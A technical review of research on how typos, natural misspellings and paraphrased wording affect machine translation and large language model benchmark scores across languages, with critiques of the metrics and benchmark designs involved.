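Peters and Martins describe the ideal test set for translation as one with the original text, a corrected version and a reference translation. Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021) had already published a small one in *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, though Peters and Martins say they know of none. It contains 2,223 Czech sentences by users of the website Reverso, with manual corrections and English translations. The translation system of Náplava and colleagues scored 43.3 BLEU on the original sentences and 50.9 on the corrected ones.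 Both scores use the same reference translations, so the difference of 7.6 points measures how much the errors lowered the score.

Many experiments on "natural" noise combine the two approaches by inserting misspellings from real writing into clean sentences. The tester controls how often each misspelling occurs and where.

### Early experiments with translation

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, used this mixed approach on French, German and Czech. They collected misspellings from Wikipedia edits and learners' writing, then replaced every word that had a misspelling in their collection. They also tested four kinds of synthetic noise: swapping two neighbouring letters, shuffling the middle letters of a word, shuffling all its letters, and replacing one letter with one from a neighbouring key.

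All the systems tested did badly on text with errors. The paper's own character-based system scored 42.5 BLEU on clean French, 17.4 with natural errors and 8.3 with keyboard errors. The higher score with natural errors doesn't show that they are milder, because they changed only about 41% of the words, while the keyboard errors changed nearly all of them.

Training on synthetic noise hardly helped with natural errors. The French system scored 18.7 on natural errors after training on shuffled words and keyboard errors, compared with 36.0 after training on natural errors. Belinkov and Bisk's synthetic noise never removes letters, but of the about 40 natural German errors they examined, 34% reflected pronunciation and 32% were missing letters, as in "erfaren" for "erfahren" (to experience).

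The success of training on natural errors may be partly memorisation. The German list covers 1,344 words with an average of 2.5 misspellings each, or about 3,400 in total. Replacing 37% of a 4-million-word training text requires about 1.5 million replacements from this list, so each misspelling appeared hundreds of times on average. The test errors came from the same list, so the system had probably seen nearly all of them in training. It scored 34.6 on them, almost the same as the 34.8 that the normally trained system scored on clean text.

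A later paper, *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019), reports that training on a mixture of synthetic noise recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the BLEU lost to natural errors. The mixture included inserted letters, which Belinkov and Bisk did not use. The training did not significantly affect translation of the Reddit posts in MTNT, perhaps because so few of their words are misspelt.

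Náplava and colleagues modelled their noise on real errors. Their program uses corrected texts in English, Czech, German and Russian to estimate how often a group of writers leaves out diacritics, misspells words, uses wrong endings or makes other kinds of error. It then scales these probabilities to reach a chosen percentage of token edits. Tokens here are words and punctuation marks, not the units of a language model.

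Real error rates differ as much between groups of writers as between languages. In Czech, the rate was 5.8% for native students, 15.6% in web discussions and 22.1% in learners' essays. English learners had rates of 6.6% to 11.7%, and the Russian texts, by learners and heritage speakers, had a rate of 6.4%. A test that uses 10% everywhere is therefore above the normal rate for some groups and below it for others.

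Performance fell roughly in proportion to the percentage of token edits, up to the highest level tested, 30%. The error mixes of different groups caused similar losses at the same percentage, so Náplava and colleagues conclude that the amount of noise matters far more than its type. There were exceptions, such as converting text to lower case, which lowered the score for finding names by 9 points in German but by more than 30 in English and Czech. This difference comes from the languages, because German capitalises all nouns, so a capital letter is little help in recognising a name.

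Training on this noise also helped with real errors. The translation system's score on the uncorrected Czech sentences rose from 43.3 to 47.0, which recovered about half of the loss.

Czech also showed how grammar can limit the benefit of spell-checking. Belinkov and Bisk ran texts with natural errors through Google's spelling checker before translating them with Google Translate. This raised the BLEU score by 4.7 points for French and 6.4 for German, but lowered it by 1.1 for Czech. They always accepted the first suggestion, but for Czech the checker often listed many possible forms of the same word.

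### Equal rates and unequal amounts

The same error rate can produce different amounts of noise in different languages. At equal character error rates, languages with longer words have a larger share of words damaged, as the earlier formula for word length shows. A rate based on words avoids this problem, but languages need different numbers of words for the same content. In one set of translated sentence pairs, the average pair has 20 words in Turkish and 31 in Hindi. Altering 10% of the words changes two in Turkish and about three in Hindi, but each Turkish word carries more of the content.

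The effect of one wrong key depends on the script. Korean groups letters into syllable blocks, and typing the block 한 (*han*) takes three keystrokes. If 10% of keystrokes are wrong, about 27% of three-keystroke blocks change. Peters and Martins split Korean text into keystrokes before adding errors, which is more realistic than replacing whole blocks at random.

The keyboard layout also affects whether an error produces another word. On a standard Arabic keyboard, ت and ن are next to each other, so one slip turns بيت (*bayt*, "house") into بين (*bayna*, "between"). Chinese needs a different simulation because people usually type the pronunciation and choose from a list of characters. Someone who types "zai" can pick 再 ("again") instead of 在 ("at"), which produces a wrong but well-formed character.

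Languages also differ in the number of tokens per word, which depends on the model as well. Peters and Martins introduced one wrong keystroke into every word and compared the token sequences before and after. They tested small OPUS models built for one language pair, the multilingual translation model NLLB, and two large language models, Tower and GPT-3.5. The last column gives the overlap between the clean and noisy Korean sequences as an F1 score, which is 100 when the two contain the same tokens.

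| Model | Tokens per English word, clean / noisy | Tokens per Portuguese word, clean / noisy | Tokens per Korean word, clean / noisy | Korean overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 1.25 / 2.71 | 1.29 / 2.62 | 1.75 / 2.93 | 33.8 |
| NLLB | 1.40 / 2.20 | 1.53 / 2.21 | 2.03 / 3.02 | 42.3 |
| Tower | 1.42 / 2.47 | 1.88 / 2.55 | 6.37 / 7.44 | 71.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.24 / 2.23 | 1.71 / 2.34 | 4.17 / 5.12 | 62.8 |

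A mistyped key adds between 0.6 and 1.5 tokens per word in all three languages. For GPT-3.5, this increases the token count of an English text by 80% but that of a Korean text by only 23%, because the Korean words were already split into several tokens.

If someone types "항국" instead of "한국" (*hanguk*, "Korea"), a tokenizer that stores the whole word as one token loses that token, while one that splits Korean into bytes keeps five of the word's six tokens. A vocabulary that covers Korean poorly can therefore make the token sequence more stable under typos. Peters and Martins did not find the same pattern in the other languages.

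Direct token flips have the opposite effect. If each token has a 10% chance of flipping, a Korean word of 6.37 tokens has about a 49% chance of changing, and an English word of 1.42 tokens has about a 14% chance. For Tower, the same token flip rate therefore damages more than three times as many words in Korean as in English. A tester who compares languages at equal token flip rates would mostly measure this difference.

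A stable token sequence does not guarantee a stable translation. Peters and Martins used COMET, a trained measure of translation quality, to score translations at error rates from 10% to 100% of words. They fitted a straight line to the scores, and its slope estimates how many COMET points a model loses if every word contains an error. These are the losses for keyboard errors in translation into English.

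| Model | From German | From French | From Portuguese | From Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 64.5 | 66.1 | 66.0 | 38.5 |
| NLLB | 20.2 | 21.8 | 23.5 | 26.4 |
| Tower | 29.5 | 31.9 | 36.6 | 23.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2 | 8.6 | 10.3 | 16.3 |

Korean has the smallest loss for OPUS and Tower, but the largest for NLLB and GPT-3.5. The noise procedure is the same for all four, so the reversal must depend at least partly on some difference between the models. Token overlap doesn't explain it, since OPUS has the lowest overlap and Tower the highest. The amount of Korean training data may matter, but OpenAI has not published it for GPT-3.5.

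The models ranked in broadly the same order on real errors. Peters and Martins translated tweets in English, German and Spanish together with manually corrected versions, and estimated the quality of each translation without a reference translation. Errors lowered estimated quality most for OPUS and least for GPT-3.5 in all four translation directions tested. For English to German, the estimated loss was 6.5 points for OPUS and 1.2 for GPT-3.5. Simulated errors can therefore help predict which model will be more robust to real errors, even if they don't predict the size of the loss.

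### Wikipedia misspellings in six languages

Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, collected misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history. They compared versions of the same page and kept pairs of removed and added words that differed by one character. The number of pairs ranged from 3,300 for Hindi to 15,000 for German.

Some of these pairs are not typing errors. In one printed example, the German "hören" ("hear") becomes "hörten" ("heard"), and in another, the Hindi word for "and" becomes a form of "keep". These changes can alter the meaning, so the clean sentence's label may not apply to the altered one.

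They trained nine models with 0.2 to 13 billion parameters on clean text for three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another (XNLI), identifying what a user's command is meant to do (SNIPS), and finding the names in a text (WikiANN). In the XNLI and SNIPS tests, they replaced up to 20% of the words, and no more than four per example, with misspellings from the list. The list contains few names, so they used simulated keyboard errors for WikiANN.

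The models lost between 2.3 and 4.3 percentage points, averaged over tasks and languages. They lost less than one point on average on SNIPS, and between 4.4 and 6.5 on XNLI. The table shows the XNLI results by language, with the losses averaged over the seven models that covered all six languages.

| Language | Words per example | Altered words per example | Share altered | Average loss, points | Loss per altered word |
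|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27 | 3.8 | 14% | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| German | 26 | 3.4 | 13% | 4.9 | 1.4 |
| Spanish | 29 | 3.2 | 11% | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| French | 30 | 3.5 | 11% | 5.1 | 1.5 |
| Hindi | 31 | 2.9 | 9% | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| Turkish | 20 | 3.2 | 15% | 4.3 | 1.3 |

Turkish has the highest share of altered words and Hindi the lowest, but the number of altered words per example is similar. The limit of four altered words per example and the different sentence lengths account for much of the difference in percentages.

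English has by far the largest loss, which is surprising because the models saw more English than any other language in training. To explain this, Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues point to the kinds of words their procedure altered. Nouns and verbs made up about 45% of the altered words in English, 35% in French, 34% in Spanish and 26% in German, where more of the errors were in words such as articles and pronouns.

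This appears to explain the English result. English examples averaged 1.8 altered nouns and verbs, compared with 0.9 in German, 1.1 in Spanish and 1.2 in French. Dividing the losses by these numbers gives a loss per altered noun or verb of 4.6 points for English, 5.6 for German, 5.3 for Spanish and 4.2 for French. The calculation is crude because errors in other words also cause some of the loss, but English no longer stands out. English probably ranked first because of which misspellings the list contained.

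The position of an error can matter as much as the number of errors. Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, misspelt one word in the second sentence of each English pair in MultiNLI, and BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 79.5%. Multilingual BERT lost 10.6 points on English XNLI with almost four altered words spread over both sentences.

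The ranking of languages also changes with model size. The smallest version of mT5, a multilingual model, lost 1.9 points in Hindi, and the largest lost 5.1. The smallest version was only 63.8% accurate on clean Hindi text, so it had fewer correct answers to lose. In English, the loss fell from 8.1 points for the smallest version to 5.3 for the largest. The largest version lost the most per altered word in Hindi, at 1.7 points, compared with 1.4 in English and 1.1 in Turkish.

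Training data may explain part of this, because mT5 was trained on more than 100 times as much English as Hindi. It can't explain the whole ranking, because the model was trained on about five times as much German as Turkish but lost more per altered word in German. Long Turkish words may remain recognisable after a one-letter error, although the study did not test this.

Comparisons between the models have similar problems. On the four languages Falcon was tested in, it lost an average of 3.7 points and multilingual BERT lost 4.2. Falcon seems less robust in the overall averages only because multilingual BERT's average, 3.6, includes other languages. On WikiANN, the largest mT5 model and multilingual BERT both lost 4.3% of their clean score. The mT5 model lost half as many points because its clean score was half as high.

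### Simulated typing in twelve languages

In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) simulated typing errors so that they could vary the error rate. Their program, MulTypo, multiplies the rate by the number of words to find how many errors to add, then adds errors until it reaches that number.

1. Choose a word with a probability proportional to the square root of its length. A nine-letter word is thus 1.5 times as likely as a four-letter one.
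2. Choose a position in the word, favouring the end and never the first letter.
3. Replace, delete or swap a letter, each with a probability of 28.25%, or insert one with a probability of 15.25%.

The program replaces a character only with one from a neighbouring key in the same row, and swaps two letters only if they are typed with different hands. It doesn't change numbers, whether written as digits or words, so it can't change the correct answer to a maths problem by altering a number. A word can receive several errors, so a rate of 70% means 70 errors per 100 words, not that 70% of words contain one.

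MulTypo simulates typing errors in Arabic, Armenian, Bengali, English, French, Georgian, German, Greek, Hebrew, Hindi, Russian and Tamil. For each language, at least 15 people judged whether the errors looked natural. In English, they accepted an average of 10.0 of 15 sentences, compared with 4.8 when the errors ignored the keyboard layout. In Arabic, the figures were 6.0 and 6.6, so the simulated errors were no more convincing than random ones. People found the errors less natural at higher error rates, so the tests at 40% and 70% are stress tests rather than imitations of normal typing.

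The study tested 18 open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Besides XNLI, the tasks were reading comprehension (Belebele), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMMLU), school maths problems (MGSM) and translation (Flores200). Each prompt included three worked examples, which also contained errors, but not in their answers.

The instruction-tuned Qwen models' average score on MGSM, across sizes and languages, fell from about 40 without errors to about 27 at an error rate of 70%. Their score on XNLI hardly changed at an error rate of 10%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors disrupt multi-step reasoning more than classification.

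Scores can also fall further on some tasks than on others. A model that guesses gets about a third of the XNLI questions right and almost none of the maths problems. One Gemma model with 4 billion parameters scored only about 56% on XNLI at the 10% rate, which is about 23 points above chance. The fine-tuned models in the Wikipedia study started with much higher scores and lost more.

A direct comparison with the Wikipedia misspellings suggests that MulTypo's errors are relatively mild. Zhao and colleagues inserted both kinds of error into English, German, French and Hindi texts and tested the same Gemma model. At a rate of 10%, the model scored 53.8 on MGSM with MulTypo and 53.3 with the Wikipedia misspellings. At 70%, it scored 38.8 and 16.4. Zhao and colleagues say that MulTypo's effects generally lie between those of the Wikipedia misspellings and those of random typing errors, but the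 model scored highest with MulTypo in 12 of their 15 comparisons.

The Wikipedia list may do more damage because it includes replacements with a different meaning, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. MulTypo also sometimes puts several errors in one word, which leaves more words intact. The difference at 70% therefore doesn't show that real typing errors are worse than simulated ones.

### Do the rankings reflect the languages?

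Zhao and colleagues report separate results for each of the eight languages covered by at least three of their tasks. The table shows how much of its clean score each family lost at an error rate of 10%. A negative number means the score rose.

| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| Greek | −0.2% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
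| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
| Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |

They conclude that models are more robust in languages that have plenty of training data and use the Latin script, and that English is consistently among the most robust. The claim about English fits Gemma and OLMo, but English ranks fifth of eight for Qwen. Greek doesn't use the Latin script, yet it lost less than German and French in two of the three families.

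The mix of tasks probably affects the ranking. Greek was not tested on MGSM, where typing errors did the most harm, and Bengali was not tested on XNLI, where they did the least. This favours Greek and counts against Bengali. Only English, German, French, Arabic and Hindi were tested on all five tasks.

The same loss in points is also a larger percentage when the clean score is low. OLMo lost 6.9% in Arabic and 6.3% in French, but in points it lost more in French (2.9) than in Arabic (2.1). Neither scale is fully fair when part of the score comes from guessing.

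Gemma and OLMo lost the most in Russian, but Qwen's loss in Russian was its third smallest. All three families faced the same kind of errors in the same tasks, which suggests that the difference comes from the models' tokenizers or training data, not from Russian spelling or the Russian keyboard. Qwen's advantage in Russian may not be reliable, because on a harder set of 60 maths problems per language, Qwen models generally lost more in Russian and Bengali than in English, German and French when there were many errors. However, each problem in that set is worth 1.7 points, so small differences mean little.

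Zhao and colleagues also found that translation from English is more robust than translation into English. Translating from English puts the errors in English text, so the comparison changes the language of the errors as well as the direction. The limit of 100 output tokens may also affect the result. In a language with many tokens per word, it could cut off even a translation of clean text, which would lower the clean score and leave less room for errors to reduce it. Peters and Martins found no general advantage for either direction. With keyboard errors, OPUS lost more quality from English to German than from German to English, while GPT-3.5 lost about the same in both directions.

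The evidence for a disadvantage is strongest for Hindi, which was tested in all five tasks and lost a larger percentage of performance than English, German and French in every model family. The largest mT5 model also lost the most performance per altered word in Hindi when the errors came from Wikipedia. Hindi's script, its tokenization and its small share of the training data could each be responsible. A tester could separate these causes by training models on equal amounts of Hindi and German with different tokenizers, then comparing them at equal numbers of damaged content words.

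## Benchmarks that test current models with altered text

Several recent benchmarks alter existing test questions and measure how much worse large language models do on them. The models are newer than most of those discussed so far and include GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025. The benchmarks differ in how and how much they change the text, and in how they check that the correct answer still applies. These differences explain some results that seem to contradict each other.

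### Alterations and checks

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applies four groups of alterations to questions from six multiple-choice tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics and logic.

- Word-level changes are typos, extra spaces, split or joined words, and the removal of stop words (very common words such as "the").
- Padding adds five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the text.
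- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrasing has GPT-4o reword the question by changing its vocabulary, its syntax or anything it likes.

Preset probabilities determine the amount of noise. For typos, the program selects each word with 50% probability, then alters each character in the selected words with 50% probability. If the program follows this description exactly, it changes about a quarter of all characters and almost half of all five-letter words. For splitting and joining, the probability is 30% per word.

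The check tests whether the altered question keeps its label and still contains the information needed to find the answer. Romanou and colleagues report that GPT-5 judged 2,400 examples of the four riskiest alterations (typos, missing stop words, splits and joins) and rejected five, a pass rate of 99.8%.

Three experts judged a smaller set and agreed with GPT-5 on 94% of the examples, which suggests a higher failure rate. If GPT-5 accepted as large a share of these as of the 2,400, the experts would have rejected about 6%. Word-level changes lower scores by 6.5 to 9.4 points, and part of that loss may come from questions that no longer contain the necessary information.

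Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, altered vocabulary and sentence structure separately. For vocabulary, Llama-3.3-70B replaced words with synonyms. For structure, a parser identified the parts of each sentence, fixed rules determined which of eight transformations (such as active to passive) were possible, and Llama carried one out. They set no replacement rate and report no human check of the results.

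One of their printed examples is a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow. Five of its 22 words changed, and the correct option changed from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". Psychologists know Maslow's theory by the first name, so a model that fails to recognise the second may still have understood the question.

*FLUKE* uses GPT-4o to make one small change at a time, from 17 categories that range from spelling to dialect. A limit on Levenshtein distance removes texts that changed more than intended. For the four classification tasks, up to four people then judged whether each text contained the intended change and was still fluent. They accepted 93% of the changes to a casual style but only 50% of those that replaced a simple word with a derived one. About 100 altered texts remain for each category and task.

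### When the correct answer changes

Some of *FLUKE*'s edits are likely to change the correct answer, so people relabel the altered texts without seeing the original labels. *FLUKE* uses the majority label as the new correct answer and drops texts that the labelers find ambiguous. Negation changed the label in 53% of the film review sentences. In coreference, where the task is to decide which of two people a pronoun refers to, negation changed the label in 49% of cases, and swapping the two people's roles changed it in 82%.

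The "unrobustness" score U compares the two results for each pair of texts:

U = (100/N) Σ |m_i − o_i|

Here o_i is 1 if the model answers original text i correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and m_i is defined the same way for the altered text, using the new label. Suppose a model correctly calls "The film was good" positive. The pair adds to U if the model also calls "The film was not good" positive, and adds nothing if it switches to negative. The method therefore doesn't need to assume that the correct answer stays the same.

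U also rises when a model gets the original wrong and the altered text right, because *FLUKE* treats this as dependence on wording too. A model that gets both wrong counts as robust, so U is best read alongside accuracy.

In a task with two possible answers, a model that never changed its answer would have a U equal to the percentage of labels that changed. For negation in coreference, that would be about 49. The eight models scored between 21 and 31, so they must have responded to many of the negations but still made many errors.

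The researchers themselves checked the changes to school maths problems. Across five large language models, the average U on these problems was 12.8 for negation and 0.8 for spelling. *FLUKE* interprets the negation result as a sign of memorisation, because the models failed to adapt to the changed premise. GPT-5 had the lowest U for negation, at 7.0, and DeepSeek R1 had 9.0. With about 100 problems per category, this difference is only two problems.

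### How much accuracy the models lose

The table shows results from Romanou and colleagues for six of their eight models, tested without worked examples in the prompt. Each loss is in percentage points and is for the most harmful alteration in the group, averaged over the six tests.

| Model | Normal accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
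| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The word-level group has more chances to produce a large loss because it contains six alterations, while each of the other groups contains three. Claude lost 4.3 points with typos and 6.5 with extra spaces, although the spaces change no letters.

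Ten very different alterations, from spaces around punctuation to free paraphrases, each lowered GPT-5's score by between 3.6 and 5.7 points, while padding barely lowered it. Claude lost less than 2 points on nine of these ten. GPT-5's losses are so similar that they may share a cause in how the test was run, rather than reflect ten separate weaknesses. Romanou and colleagues ran each condition only once and used GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so the figures may not apply to its normal use.

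Some of the largest losses probably reflect answers in the wrong format. With quotation marks at both ends, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 43.5% to 21.9%. With worked examples in the prompt, it fell from 33.1% to 10.7%, below the 20% to 25% expected from guessing among four or five options. The benchmark counts an answer only if the model puts its letter inside a special answer tag, which the model probably often failed to do.

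On the programming benchmark HumanEval, word-level changes reduced Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model copied split words such as "numbe r" into its programs, which then failed to run. This is a failure if a user expects the model to repair the text, but it is weak evidence of whether the model understood the task.

Romanou and colleagues compared Claude's answers with and without written step-by-step reasoning when the text had typos, missing stop words and extra spaces. Reasoning reduced the loss only slightly, from 2.79 to 2.38 points. These losses are smaller than those in the table partly because the comparison weights every question equally, while the table weights every test equally. The comparison also leaves out questions for which the program couldn't extract an answer.

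### Which changes do the most harm

*FLUKE* concludes that models are generally less robust to fluent changes than to corrupted text, such as words with swapped letters. Romanou and colleagues found nearly the opposite, with word-level noise lowering every model's performance much more than paraphrasing did.

The amount of noise can explain much of this disagreement. A typical spelling change in *FLUKE* affects a single word, such as "beautifull", while the typo setting in *Brittlebench* selects half of the words. A rewritten sentence can easily do more harm than one misspelt word but less than many. Neither study establishes which kind of change is worse when the amount of change is the same.

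Negation is a fluent change, but unlike most typos, it often changes the correct answer. *FLUKE*'s conclusion doesn't depend on negation alone, though. Changing active sentences to passive keeps the meaning, and in coreference it produced an average U of 26.2, compared with 5.5 for spelling. GPT-5 had a U of 9.5 on this change, while the three older models (BERT, GPT-2 and T5) had values between 35 and 41.

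The effect of a change also depends on the task. The same change to the passive produced an average U of only 2.6 on the maths problems. When the task was finding names, capitalisation was more harmful than negation.

Kostić and colleagues report that replacing words with synonyms lowers scores more than changing sentence structure. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, the 23 models they tested lost an average of 7.7 points with synonyms and 1.6 with new structures. On SQuAD, where models have to find answers in Wikipedia passages, the losses were closer, at 3.4 and 2.7 points.

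Altered technical terms may explain why synonyms lowered MMLU scores so much. In SQuAD, Llama had to leave the correct answer in the passage unchanged, but in MMLU it could also reword the answer options, as in the Maslow example. When Romanou and colleagues had GPT-4o change the vocabulary of questions from six tests, including MMLU, Claude and the open models lost less than one point on average, although GPT-5 lost 4.8. A synonym test that left the answer options unchanged would show how much of the 7.7-point loss comes from rewording them.

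### Separating wording from difficulty

A model's answers can vary because some questions are harder than others or because different versions of the same question lead to different answers. Romanou and colleagues separate these two sources. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let q_i be the share of versions of question i that the model answers correctly. The total variance is

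Var(Y) = Var(q_i) + mean of q_i(1 − q_i)

The first term measures differences in difficulty between questions, and the second measures changes between versions of the same question. The brittleness score is the second term divided by the total.

Suppose a model answers ten questions, each in ten versions. It gets eight of the questions right in nine of their ten versions and the other two right in only one. Its accuracy is 74%, so the total variance is 0.74 × 0.26, or about 0.19. The variance between versions is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for every question, so the brittleness score is 0.09 / 0.19, or about 47%.

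Wording accounted for roughly half of the variance for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial models. The model in the example scores near one half even though it gives its usual result, right or wrong, in nine versions out of ten, so a score near one half doesn't mean that half of the answers change.

The score can also be misleading when models differ in accuracy. A second model that answers each of the ten questions correctly in nine versions out of ten has an accuracy of 90% and is exactly as stable as the first. But all the questions are equally hard for it, so its brittleness score is 100%. A model that guesses every answer at random also scores close to 100% if there are many versions.

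Wording accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models have reached a similar level on these tests, so they differ mainly in robustness. This is plausible for MMLU, but on GPQA guessing could produce the same pattern, because a model that doesn't know the answer may pick a different option each time.

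The result also depends on the chosen alterations, as Romanou and colleagues acknowledge. Harsher ones would raise the score. Each version is run only once, so any random variation in a model's answers also counts as an effect of wording.

### Changes in model rankings

Romanou and colleagues ranked their six open models on each test before and after each alteration, and the order changed in 63% of cases. Six models form 15 pairs, and a single reversed pair is enough for the ranking to count as changed. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, describes the result as a reversal between two models in 63% of cases, which could be misread to mean that any two models are more likely than not to swap places.

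Rank correlations give a better idea of the size of the changes. Spearman's correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and falls as models move further from their original places. For typos, it averaged 0.82. That is close to the 0.83 that would result if, among six models, the first swapped places with the second, the third with the fourth, and the fifth with the sixth, reversing three of the 15 pairs. Line breaks and quotation marks had larger effects, with correlations of 0.63 and 0.67.

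Kostić and colleagues compared rankings of 23 models using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse. With 253 pairs and no ties, their τ values correspond to the following numbers of reversed pairs. AMEGA consists of open questions about clinical cases.

| Test | τ, synonyms | Reversed pairs | τ, sentence structure | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
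| MMLU | 0.98 | about 3 | 0.99 | about 1 |
| SQuAD | 0.93 | about 9 | 0.87 | about 16 |
| AMEGA | 0.89 | about 14 | 0.87 | about 16 |

Synonyms caused the largest loss on MMLU but hardly changed the order of the models, because most of the stronger ones lost a similar number of points. Kostić and colleagues call leaderboards for complex tasks brittle, and some models changed position. GPT-4.1-Nano, for example, fell from 8th to 12th on SQuAD with synonyms. Still, at least 93% of model pairs kept their order in every test.

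The models ranged from about 0.3 to 235 billion parameters, so many pairs were too far apart for their ranking to reverse easily. The evidence is a reason not to choose between two models with nearly equal scores based on one version of a test, but it gives much less reason to doubt large differences in score.

### Size and normal accuracy as guides to robustness

On MMLU, Kostić and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between the logarithm of a model's size and the points it lost when words were replaced with synonyms. They conclude that larger models can be more fragile. But small models have fewer correct answers to lose, and some of those are lucky guesses.

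Subtracting 25%, the score expected from guessing, from each model's normal score removes most of this pattern. Qwen3 then loses 24% of the remaining score at 4 billion parameters and 16% at 235 billion. Gemma 3 loses 18% to 19% at 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models lost fewer points even without this correction.

How much a larger model helps also depends on the kind of change. *FLUKE* compared three sizes of Llama 3.1 on maths problems. For spelling changes, U fell from 10 at 8 billion parameters to 2 at both 70 and 405 billion. For negation, U was 22, 17 and 18 at the same three sizes.

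Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, found that high accuracy on normal text doesn't guarantee robustness to typos in smaller models. They tested how well 41 open models with up to 9 billion parameters identify what a user wants, using eight main datasets. To test robustness, they inserted, deleted or replaced random characters in 500 commands to a voice assistant.

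Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest normal accuracy on these commands, 71.8%, but lost 11.7 points with typos. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 62.4% and lost only 1.3 points, so it scored about one point higher on the altered commands, roughly 61% to 60%. Ganesh and colleagues used only one set of random typos, so this small lead could easily disappear with another set. The large difference in losses is more convincing, but a correlation across many models would be stronger evidence than comparing two.

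They also found that converting the commands to lower case had exactly zero effect on each of the 28 models with a normal accuracy above 30%. This suggests that the commands were already in lower case. If so, this part of the test provides no evidence of robustness.

### Shared definitions

Two benchmarks can both report results for "typos" but change the text in very different ways. Tran developed perturber, a program with 68 fixed definitions of alterations in 11 families, so that different researchers can apply the same alteration. The user supplies a text, the name of an alteration, its settings and a seed (a number that fixes the random choices). The program returns the altered text but doesn't run or score a model.

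This solves the problem of different procedures, but only for alterations that follow fixed rules. In Tran's tests, such alterations gave the same output in 20 repetitions with each of five seeds, and the software library and the web service produced identical texts in all 378 comparisons. Alterations that rely on a language model, such as paraphrases, are not guaranteed to come out the same each time, so researchers who want to compare results for them would need to share the altered texts themselves.

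The same settings can produce different amounts of noise. Five quotation marks at each end add ten characters, which is 20% of a 50-character question but only 1% of a 1,000-character passage. Researchers therefore need to report how much each text changed, preferably as the token-edit distance under each model's tokenizer.

A shared definition doesn't settle whether an alteration preserves meaning either. Tran had Llama-3.3-70B compare 313 pairs of original and altered texts. The model rated the meaning as the same for all the formatting and padding changes, but for only 74% of the word-level changes. The average was 67% across all the alterations that the program classes as preserving meaning.

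These rates are far below the 99.8% that Romanou and colleagues report, but one judge assessed whether the texts meant the same thing, and the other whether the expected answer still applied. The lower rates also come from only six original texts. Tran treats these rates as a demonstration and doesn't propose a single threshold for all kinds of alteration.

The same rule can also preserve meaning in one text and change it in another. One of the 68 definitions removes accents, which is harmless in "café" but can make different Vietnamese words identical. Another removes stop words but keeps question words, negations and logical terms. In *Brittlebench*, deleting words such as "of" or "to" sometimes made the relation between two quantities unclear. Even a careful list of protected words therefore needs checking against the questions in each test.
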